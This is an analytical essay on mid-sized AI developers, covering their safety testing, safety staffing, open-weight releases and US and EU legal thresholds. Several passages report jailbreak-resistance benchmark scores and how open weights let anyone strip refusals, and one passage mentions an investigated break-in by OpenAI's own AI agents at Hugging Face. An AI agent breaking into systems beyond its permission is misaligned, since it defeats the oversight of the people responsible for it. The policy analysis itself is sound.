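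The preview also solved 93% of the challenges in Cybench, which come from security competitions. Opus 4.7 had scored 96% on a slightly smaller set. By then, Anthropic was looking for harder tests because the latest models solved nearly all challenges of this kind. Easy hacking tests are no longer informative for Mistral either, and harder ones take more expert time to build.

### Everyday harms and small projects

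Mid-sized developers look better on ordinary social harms, though their results vary widely. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scored each report from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to make sense of the result) on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and data labelers' working conditions.

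The scores measure how much developers disclose, so a detailed report on a bad test would still score well. Four giant labs (Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic) averaged 0.93. Nine roughly mid-sized developers averaged 0.54, with Cohere at 1.0, Ai2 at 0.6, Mistral at 0.32 and Z.ai at 0.29. Cohere's reports were about twice as detailed as Anthropic's, which scored 0.51, although Anthropic has a much fuller record on dangerous capabilities.

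Cohere did best on bias, offensive content and unequal performance across groups of people, again the problems its corporate customers would notice. Interviews with ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers suggest the same motive. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Two community projects in the sample scored above the mid-sized average. BigScience, a large international collaboration, got 0.86, and EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers, got 0.61. Both are unusually well organised and include researchers with a professional interest in documentation, so they are poor guides to what a few people do when they quickly adapt a downloaded model.

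There is hardly any systematic record of testing for projects like that. Outsiders are unlikely to supply one, because they would first have to search hundreds of thousands of open models for the few capable enough to matter.

### Outsiders who test without an invitation

Open weights give outsiders access that the giant labs don't offer. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about five levels of access for outside testers, from the ordinary public service up to reading and changing the model's parameters. Google DeepMind offered up to the second level, with safety filters switched off, and OpenAI and Meta offered up to the third, a helpful-only model. Anyone who downloads Mistral Large 4 has the fifth level, and can retrain the model, remove its refusals and publish their findings without asking Mistral.

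The drawback is that outsiders get the weights at the same time as everyone else, when a bad result can no longer stop the release. It can still prompt companies to fix their software or the developer to be more careful next time. Outsiders also need hardware. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, which fill a terabyte of memory at one byte each. That takes at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, more than most university groups have to spare.

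AISI and CAISI both tested the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so a mid-sized developer's model can receive government testing that the developer didn't commission. GLM-5.2 was one of the strongest open-weight models at the time, and a weaker model from a less prominent developer might not get the same attention.

Reuel and colleagues found a similar pattern for social harms. American models received the most outside evaluations, followed by Chinese ones. The researchers think popularity is the main reason, though part of the pattern may come from their own selection, which favoured well-known models. The outside evaluations were far more detailed than the developers' own, scoring 2.64 on average against 0.77. But outsiders reported almost nothing about things only the developer knows, such as who labelled the training data and how much they earned.

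Automated benchmarks cover developers more evenly because adding another model takes little extra work. Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark covered all three mid-sized developers in the institute's index. On its test of how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards, where 1 is a perfect score, Z.ai scored 0.80, DeepSeek 0.68 and Mistral Large 3 0.47, compared with OpenAI's 0.99. Mistral's weakness was therefore public, even though the company had said little about its own testing.

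MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, from an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks, rates an older Mistral model "Very Good" in French, but the rating applies to the model combined with a filter on its answers, not to the open weights alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that every model in the consortium's tests became less safe when testers used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. These benchmarks also measure what a model will say, so they can't replace testing to find out what it can do.

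### More customers or a longer queue

Mid-sized developers could help support independent testers. Apollo Research worked with three of the five giant labs, and a tester with so few large clients might hesitate to upset one. With a dozen more clients, losing one would matter less. Testers can also reuse much of their material, so a second or third client costs less to serve than the first.

So far there is little sign of this demand. Z.ai bought no independent tests before release, and Mistral turned to security companies, some of which are also potential customers. Booz Allen, an American contractor, ran its own benchmark on Mistral Large 4 and reported that the model found as many flaws in source code as other leading models. This is evidence that businesses will pay to learn whether a model is useful, but not that they will pay to learn whether it could help someone else do harm.

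The opposite worry is that mid-sized developers add more models when too many are already waiting to be tested. In the sample that Reuel and colleagues collected, the number of model releases rose from 17 in 2022 to 38 in 2023 and 74 in 2024. Over the same years, the average detail score of developers' reports fell from 0.84 to 0.58 and then 0.55, and it reached 0.42 in the first three quarters of 2025. The sample was not meant to count every release, and reporting also got worse at some giant labs, so mid-sized developers are not solely responsible. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early models but only vaguely for its latest. Stanford HAI describes a similar decline in an index of model transparency, from an average score of 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

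The evidence is currently stronger that new clients would lengthen the queue for testing. METR was short of capacity even for a flagship OpenAI model, and new clients can't quickly increase the number of people who know how to test models for biological weapons risks. If demand rose suddenly, the giant labs could outbid other developers for testers' time. A larger market would help mainly over several years, and only if mid-sized developers started to pay for tests that they now mostly skip.

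### Adapted versions

A test of a base model, the version that others download and adapt, is weak evidence of whether an adapted version will refuse harmful requests, because further training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. Adapting a model or connecting it to new tools can also give it new skills. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b*, a reference page for Mistral Medium 3.5, therefore recommends additional testing of both original and adapted models with data from the intended use.

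Large developers have this problem too. Google DeepMind made small changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests and didn't mention them in the summary it published with the model. Mistral Large 4 changed much more in three weeks, but Mistral trained it on 3,800 advanced chips. A small project can remove refusals far more easily than it can match that gain in ability.

This makes a thorough test of the base model more useful than it first appears. The developer can act as a hostile user would, removing the model's refusals, training it on material related to the danger and giving it good tools. The EU's code of practice lists this kind of retraining as a method of elicitation. If the model still can't do anything dangerous, most cheap adaptations of it probably can't either. That conclusion is less certain if a well-funded group spends more on retraining than the testers did, or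 if someone later finds a better technique.

One good evaluation could therefore cover hundreds of small projects that can't run their own tests. Mid-sized developers are well placed to run it because they make several of the strongest models that small projects adapt, and they can test them while it is still possible to withhold the weights.

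## Where safety researchers work

Mid-sized developers appear to employ very few safety researchers. Most of those counted so far work for non-profits, universities or giant labs. But outside researchers often study open-weight models, and mid-sized developers make several of the best ones. These developers may therefore contribute more to safety research by releasing models than by hiring researchers.

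### Counts of staff

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and say how many full-time researchers and engineers each team had. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting ten or more people in a "Safety Center" that works on product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving sizes, and the institute published no answer from Google DeepMind. The question covered both product safety and long-term research, so the totals would have combined fairly different jobs even if every company had given numbers.

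The latest count of the whole field dates from September 2025. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated how many people work full time on technical AI safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The estimates draw on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and McAleese describes each final number as "an intuitive guess". They add up to 604 full-time staff at 66 active organisations. Sorting those organisations by type gives roughly these shares:

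| Employer | Technical safety staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits and independent researchers | 254 | 42% |
| Universities | 136 | 23% |
| Giant labs | 90 | 15% |
| Start-ups and other companies | 73 | 12% |
| Governments | 51 | 8% |
| Mid-sized developers | 0 | 0% |

Britain's AISI was the largest employer in McAleese's count, with 50 safety researchers, followed by Anthropic with 40, METR with 31, Google DeepMind with 30, OpenAI with 15 and Meta with 5. McAleese counted none at mid-sized developers. Z.ai's survey answer suggests that this is too low, and McAleese may have missed other small teams that work on products. A separate list of about 490 people in AI policy, governance and advocacy also includes no one from a mid-sized developer.

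The figures for the giant labs are probably also too low. One reader of the post said DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and McAleese acknowledged that the method could miss many people who work on safety only some of the time.

Olson's (2026) March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. Only six months earlier, McAleese had found 15 at OpenAI. Hiring can't plausibly explain a 13-fold difference, so the two counts must use very different definitions, and Mentat notes that the column's definition is unclear. If Olson's total replaces McAleese's figures for those labs, the giant labs' share of the field rises from 15% to 42%.

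By Olson's figures, safety staff make up 3.4% of the workforce at the four labs. At the same proportion, a developer with 300 staff would employ about ten safety researchers, and one or two dozen such developers would employ 120 to 240. The middle tier would then be about as important an employer of safety researchers as all the universities on McAleese's list, but there is no sign that it is a substantial source of safety jobs now.

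### Counts of papers

The Future of Life Institute also counted the safety papers that nine companies published between January 2023 and May 2026. It included work that might help prevent large-scale harm, either from misuse or from models that act against their developers' intentions. It left out papers on factual errors and the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic had 46 papers, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral and xAI had none.

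The giant labs therefore published 123 of the 127 papers, or 97%. xAI published none, which shows that a lot of computing power doesn't guarantee safety research. The institute didn't examine Cohere, Ai2 or Moonshot, so the count doesn't cover them. A firm can also do useful safety work without publishing it, especially if its team mostly builds filters for its own products.

Companies probably write a small part of the safety literature. The nine companies published 41 of the counted papers in 2025. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI research treats racial harm, found 1,282 safety papers at the conferences it covered in 2025, up from 34 in 2020. Calculating the companies' share from these two counts would be misleading because the definitions differ and not every company paper appears at a conference.

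*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a still broader definition that includes the reliability of products already in use. With the help of an OpenAI model, it identified 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers, or about one in eight, as safety and reliability research. The papers were written between January 2020 and March 2025 and came from five dominant companies and six American universities. The sample includes no mid-sized developers, so part of their apparent absence from safety research may reflect which organizations people have studied.

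### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

If a mid-sized developer closes or loses its staff, its safety researchers have to find work elsewhere. In the three best-known cases, all from 2024, large companies hired the leaders and many of the researchers. Microsoft took most of Inflection's staff, and Amazon made a similar deal with Adept. *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with about 30 of its researchers.

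Character.AI had raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation the year before, but its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that training frontier models was hard to finance "on even a very large start-up budget". The company switched to other developers' models, and what remained of Adept also stopped developing models.

Lazzaro doesn't report how many people worked on safety at any of the three, before or after the deals, so we don't know whether their safety staff moved, or whether those who did kept working on safety. The audit of the White House commitments gave Inflection no credit for red-teaming its own models, but the company may have had a team that published nothing. If safety staff were as rare at Character.AI as at the giant labs, about one of the 30 researchers who went to Google would have worked on safety. Each deal probably affected few safety jobs.

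Character.AI said it would focus on its consumer chatbots, which simulate conversations with celebrities and characters. A company that stops training models can still need safety staff to keep such chatbots from harming users, though it isn't clear how many Character.AI had left.

### Would fewer employers mean less dissent?

Of the safety researchers on McAleese's list, 85% don't work for a giant lab. The labour-market argument for mid-sized developers is that safety researchers with fewer potential employers are less free to disagree with their current ones, but this assumes that they need to work for a developer.

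But some work is very hard to do from outside a lab. Normally, only a developer's own staff can change how its best model is trained, and giant labs often have stronger models than the public can use. Anthropic and OpenAI offer outside researchers free use of their models, typically worth up to $1,000, and reserve deeper access for a few testing partners. Large safety teams at giant labs therefore have an advantage that a researcher would lose by moving to a non-profit and partly lose by moving to Mistral.

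The argument also holds only if mid-sized developers make it noticeably easier to leave a giant lab. Suppose each employer has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of offering a researcher a suitable job, and employers decide independently. With *n* possible employers, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

| Employers the researcher would consider | Number | Chance of an offer |
|---|---|---|
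| Other giant labs | 4 | 19% |
| Other giant labs and 15 mid-sized developers | 19 | 62% |
| Other giant labs and the 62 other organisations on McAleese's list | 66 | 97% |
| All of these | 81 | 98% |

Mid-sized developers matter a lot to someone who will only work for a company that trains large models, and hardly at all to someone who would be happy at METR or a university. The 97% figure is too optimistic, because some of the organisations have only one or two people and many employers want the same few candidates. But McAleese estimates that the number of technical safety staff grows by 21% a year, which would add about 127 jobs to the 604 in a year. A dozen mid-sized developers would provide about as many if they staffed safety as the giant labs do.

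But non-profits and institutes aren't always independent of the giant labs. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a research fund that AISI created, and Google DeepMind has a fund that gives out $5–15 million a year. Staff from both companies and from Anthropic mentor researchers at MATS, a training programme for people entering the field. Someone who leaves OpenAI for a non-profit may still depend on OpenAI for money or access. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable funding or mentoring from the mid-sized developers in its index, so outside researchers can't turn to those developers for support instead.

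Some prominent people who left one giant lab went to another. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. Lazzaro (2024) suggested in May that distrust of OpenAI was helping rivals such as Anthropic to recruit, and by October was calling Anthropic a "landing pad" for key figures from OpenAI.

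I think the best version of the labour-market argument is that a middle tier of developers gives dissatisfied researchers a chance to build a serious alternative, although that alternative may become another competitor in the race. For example, people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic as a start-up in 2021.

Researchers who can't easily leave must also be less willing to speak up, though there is little direct evidence of this. The most prominent recent case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on October 1, 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) gives both sides.

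OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few further details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that the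 way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. If OpenAI is right, the case is about confidentiality, which a mid-sized employer would also enforce. If the researchers are right, other staff may now be more cautious with outside evaluators, which would weaken third-party evaluation even if nobody else loses a job. Neither account shows that a shortage of employers caused the problem. Testing that would require knowing whether colleagues with good outside offers spoke more freely than those without.

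Other researchers have dissented by leaving. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models rather than on safety, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that got 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Such warnings get attention largely because of where the person worked, so a resignation from MiniMax would probably get much less.

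Researchers can also press for change without leaving. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt inside their own companies. Researchers with scarce skills can have considerable influence even when there are few employers, because those employers compete for them. Junior staff have less influence because they are easier to replace.

Researchers who moved to a mid-sized developer wouldn't necessarily find it easier to dissent. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies for staff who report wrongdoing, but the Future of Life Institute found no clear channel for such reports at Z.ai. Having several giant labs with different leaders, and well-funded institutes outside them, probably matters more for dissent than having many mid-sized firms.

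### What outside researchers get from open models

Open weights let outside researchers study the calculations behind a model's answers as well as the answers. A fully open model also includes its training data, its training code and copies saved at different stages of training. Ai2's OLMo models are the best-known example.

Suppose a model gives a surprisingly good answer about a dangerous virus. The weights may help a researcher find which internal parts produce the answer. The training data can show whether the model was trained on that answer, and copies saved during training can show when the ability appeared. With enough computing power, the researcher could also test a possible safety measure directly by removing the relevant documents, retraining the model and checking whether the ability disappears. They couldn't run this test with the weights alone.

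Lambert's Interconnects essay calls mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal calculations in detail, one of the heaviest users of OLMo. Lambert gives no figures, but many people might benefit, considering how small the field is. McAleese's list has 82 people at nine interpretability organisations outside the giant labs, compared with 90 safety staff of every kind at the giant labs. Many interpretability projects outside the labs need only open weights, so not all depend on Ai2.

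If Ai2 stopped training models, researchers would keep the ones they had already downloaded. The damage would come gradually, as those models became less like the systems people use. A finding about how an older model stores facts might still hold for newer ones, but an older model may be too weak for studying how an AI agent hides a mistake during a long task.

This risk is fairly realistic. Lambert describes high-profile departures from Ai2 and argues that rising costs have begun to push non-profits away from training models near the frontier. Partial substitutes include the Marin project, led by Stanford professor Percy Liang, which also develops fully open models, and DeepSeek, which publishes some copies of its models saved during training.

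Researchers would also lose open-weight releases from mid-sized companies. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's best model is roughly three months ahead of Amazon's. If Moonshot and similar developers stopped releasing their model weights, outside researchers might have to study systems about three months older, unless Alibaba or another large company filled the gap. But fewer people would be able to misuse the newest open models, which would bring some gain in safety.

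Fully open models near the frontier are the hardest to replace because so few developers make them. Losing Ai2 could therefore harm safety research more than losing a mid-sized company with far more staff and revenue.

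## Size thresholds in law and the cost of compliance

American state laws on AI safety require little or nothing of most mid-sized developers, while the EU's rules can apply to them in full. Research on other kinds of regulation suggests that heavy compliance requirements could hurt mid-sized firms more than large ones. For now, though, the state exemptions probably matter more for safety than this burden does, because they let many developers release capable open-weight models without testing whether the models are dangerous.

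### American rules

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under the same control, so a small frontier developer owned by Google would count as large.

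Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must explain how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The law covers three causes: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's or user's control. With each new frontier model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

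A frontier developer with less revenue has far fewer duties. It must publish basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report it. But the law does not require it to have a framework or to test. The law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. Anthropic currently takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

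New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two thresholds. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and makes large frontier developers register with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

An earlier version of the act was stricter. It defined large developers by computing power instead of revenue and allowed fines of up to $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The switch to revenue helps well-funded start-ups. Reflection AI or Thinking Machines could spend large sums of investors' money on a training run and still face only the lighter duties, as long as its revenue stayed low.

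Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that uses the same thresholds but adds an audit requirement. From 2028, large frontier developers must pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. A developer that first qualifies as large after the rule starts has 90 days before the duty applies, which isn't long to find one of the few organisations that could do the audit.

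The three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. One compliance framework can serve all three states, which keeps costs down. Congress could still replace these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them but would let the federal government block unsafe models.

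The main federal measure so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

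No mid-sized developer signed the accord, but it may make outside audits harder for them to get. Six of the world's richest companies are now looking for auditors at the same time, and METR was already too busy to evaluate one of OpenAI's flagship models. A mid-sized developer that wanted an audit this winter would have to wait behind those six companies.

### European rules

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold and has no revenue test. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Its developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases the weights under a free and open-source licence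 needs only the copyright policy and the summary. Moonshot's and MiniMax's licences probably don't qualify, because they require larger businesses to make a separate agreement.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the developer releases the model's weights. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

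Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to firms with less than €500 million in revenue. A firm with €100 million in revenue could therefore be fined up to 15% of it, compared with 3% for a firm with €50 billion.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also lists xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories when the Commission first published the list in August 2025. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that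 Meta declined to sign.

Of the ten best-known mid-sized developers, only Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha have signed. All three are European or Canadian. Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek and the three American developers have not signed. Developers that haven't signed must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show that they comply in some other way.

The small number of signatures is a little surprising, because signing should suit a firm with few lawyers. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories more predictability and less administrative work, and Bertuzzi reports that observers expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

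The EU also gives some relief to smaller firms, although most successful mid-sized developers are too big for it. A small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff, and either revenue of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. In 2025, the Commission created a category above this for "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either up to €150 million in revenue or up to €129 million on the balance sheet. That November, it proposed extending several of the AI Act's concessions to them as part of its Digital Omnibus.

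Those concessions mostly apply to companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, and include simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. The Act's separate article on fines for general-purpose models has no discount for small firms. The code calls for independent outsiders to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it excuses a developer that searched early and found nobody qualified. Smaller signatories can also ask the EU's AI Office for help.

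### What three developers owe

The table applies these rules to Anthropic and to two invented cases, a mid-sized developer and a small project. The mid-sized developer has 300 staff, $200 million in revenue and a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The small project consists of three volunteers who retrain a downloaded model on eight rented chips over two weekends.

| Rule | Anthropic | Mid-sized developer | Small project |
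|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York, from 2027 | Much the same, plus registration and fees | Nothing | Nothing |
| Illinois, from 2027–28 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | All duties for systemic risk | All duties for systemic risk | Usually nothing |
| White House accord | Outside auditor, internal controls, board review (voluntary) | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |

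The EU's rules don't apply to the volunteers because the Commission generally treats someone who adapts a model as its provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training computation. Eight H100 chips, each doing a useful 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would complete about 10^21 operations in four days. A third of the estimated training computation for Z.ai's cheap GLM-5.3-Flash is about 10^24 operations, a thousand times as much. California's law has a similar effect, because it covers only a person who has used enough computing power to pass the threshold.

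Mistral is probably in the same position as the invented mid-sized developer, at least on computing power. If the 3,800 chips it used for Mistral Large 4 were no faster than H100s, 10^25 operations would take about 76 days and 10^26 would take more than two years. Newer chips are several times faster, so Mistral could cross the American threshold if it trained for long enough, but it could cross the European one much more easily.

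Z.ai could soon face the heavier American duties. At its August rate of revenue, it would take in about $800 million in the second half of 2026, putting it well above $500 million for the year. If it also trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would count as a large frontier developer in 2027. An American state might struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing, however.

### Do rules shrink the middle?

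The most relevant general evidence comes from *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), which estimates the share of a workplace's wage bill that pays for regulatory compliance. The estimates combine data on the occupations at American workplaces between 2002 and 2014 with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The share averaged 1.34%. It rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell.

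A peak in the middle makes sense if exemptions protect the smallest firms and the largest spread fixed costs over more staff. The result may not apply directly to mid-sized AI developers, even though many have a few hundred employees. The figures cover all kinds of regulation and mostly ordinary businesses, and a workplace with 500 people may belong to a company with 50,000.

The amounts also look manageable. A developer with 500 staff who each cost $300,000 a year would have a wage bill of $150 million. 1.34% of that is about $2 million, much less than the $20 million testing programme in the earlier example. Paperwork would probably cost an AI developer less than the testing a law required.

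Rules that start at a particular size can also discourage growth. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines French firms from 1995 to 2007. At 50 employees, a firm had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. Many firms stopped just below 50. In 2000, about 400 manufacturing firms had 49 workers and only about 160 had 50. That drop is much sharper than the one Hsieh and Olken found at India's threshold of 100.

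Garicano and colleagues fitted an economic model to these data and estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages adjusted as slowly as they do in France, or 0.9% if wages could fall freely. Small firms gained from weaker competition and cheaper labour. Workers lost the most, and large firms lost somewhat.

An AI developer near $500 million in revenue could face a similar choice. Suppose it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, and the duties for large frontier developers would cost it $10 million a year. At $500 million in revenue, it makes $100 million. Just above that, it makes $90 million, and it needs $550 million in revenue to make $100 million again. A slow-growing firm might stay below the threshold, but a firm that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in about seven weeks.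 Mid-sized AI developers are mostly growing quickly or struggling to survive, so few of them are likely to settle just below a threshold as French manufacturers did.

A developer can more easily keep computing power below a limit, because it chooses the size of its training run. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP can't show whether any developer does this, because it leaves out models that are clearly below that threshold.

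The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, shows what can happen when a demanding law applies to firms of nearly every size. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left probably had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. The paper estimated that in the long run, the law would cut both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

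The law also helped the largest technology suppliers, at least for a while. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised market concentration by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

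*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries by how much they sold to Europeans and found that exposure to the GDPR cut profits by about 8% on average. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much, while large ones showed no significant loss.

These studies make it plausible that uniform AI rules would push out smaller firms. Many customers of mid-sized AI developers want evidence of compliance, which gives these developers an advantage the apps lacked. A European bank choosing a model may well prefer one from a signatory of the code, and Mistral and Cohere could win business that way. But if customers assume that a famous supplier is safer, as the websites may have done, OpenAI would benefit instead.

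So far, AI law doesn't seem to have driven any mid-sized developer out. The best-known departures, such as Inflection's and Character.AI's, came in 2024, before any of these duties applied. Future laws could still drive developers out, particularly if they required outside audits of firms with revenue well below $500 million.

### What the exemptions leave out

California's legislators exempted smaller firms because they wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

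A reasonable argument for this approach is that new dangers usually appear first in the most capable models, so watching a few leading developers should give governments some warning. Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, so if Anthropic reported a dangerous new ability in January, California might have until spring or summer before people could download a model with a similar ability.

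The state could do little with that time, because its Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions once a year, starting by January 1, 2027, and can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission could act faster by designating a particular model. An early warning may also help companies fix their software or improve their defences, but it wouldn't make the open-weight developer test anything before release.

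The gap is widest for a developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue below $500 million. California law effectively treats such a model as a frontier model but requires little more from its developer than product information and incident reports. The law counts making a model available for modification as deployment, so the developer must provide the product information even if it releases the weights. A test of whether the model helps with biological weapons would be far more useful to someone worried about misuse than a list of the languages it supports.

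New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research and the Empire AI consortium, according to BillTrack50. Exemptions like this protect researchers who would otherwise struggle to pay for compliance. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly gives some open-source organisations lighter duties. Few academic projects can afford 10^26 FLOP, so New York's exemption probably reduces safety very little today.

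California has also tried to make outside assessment easier to buy. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The assessment scheme is voluntary, according to the office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813. Mid-sized developers could share a recognised assessor's safety services, but those that now skip testing would still have to choose to pay for them.

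### Supervising a few firms

A shortage of mid-sized developers could make regulators' work easier. If the five giant labs each sent California four summaries of internal risk a year, officials would have 20 to read and could get to know each company well. The Commission can concentrate on whether a short list of signatories follows the code. A small group can also agree quickly. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea for the White House accord came out of a state dinner, and that the president and six companies had signed it about a week later.

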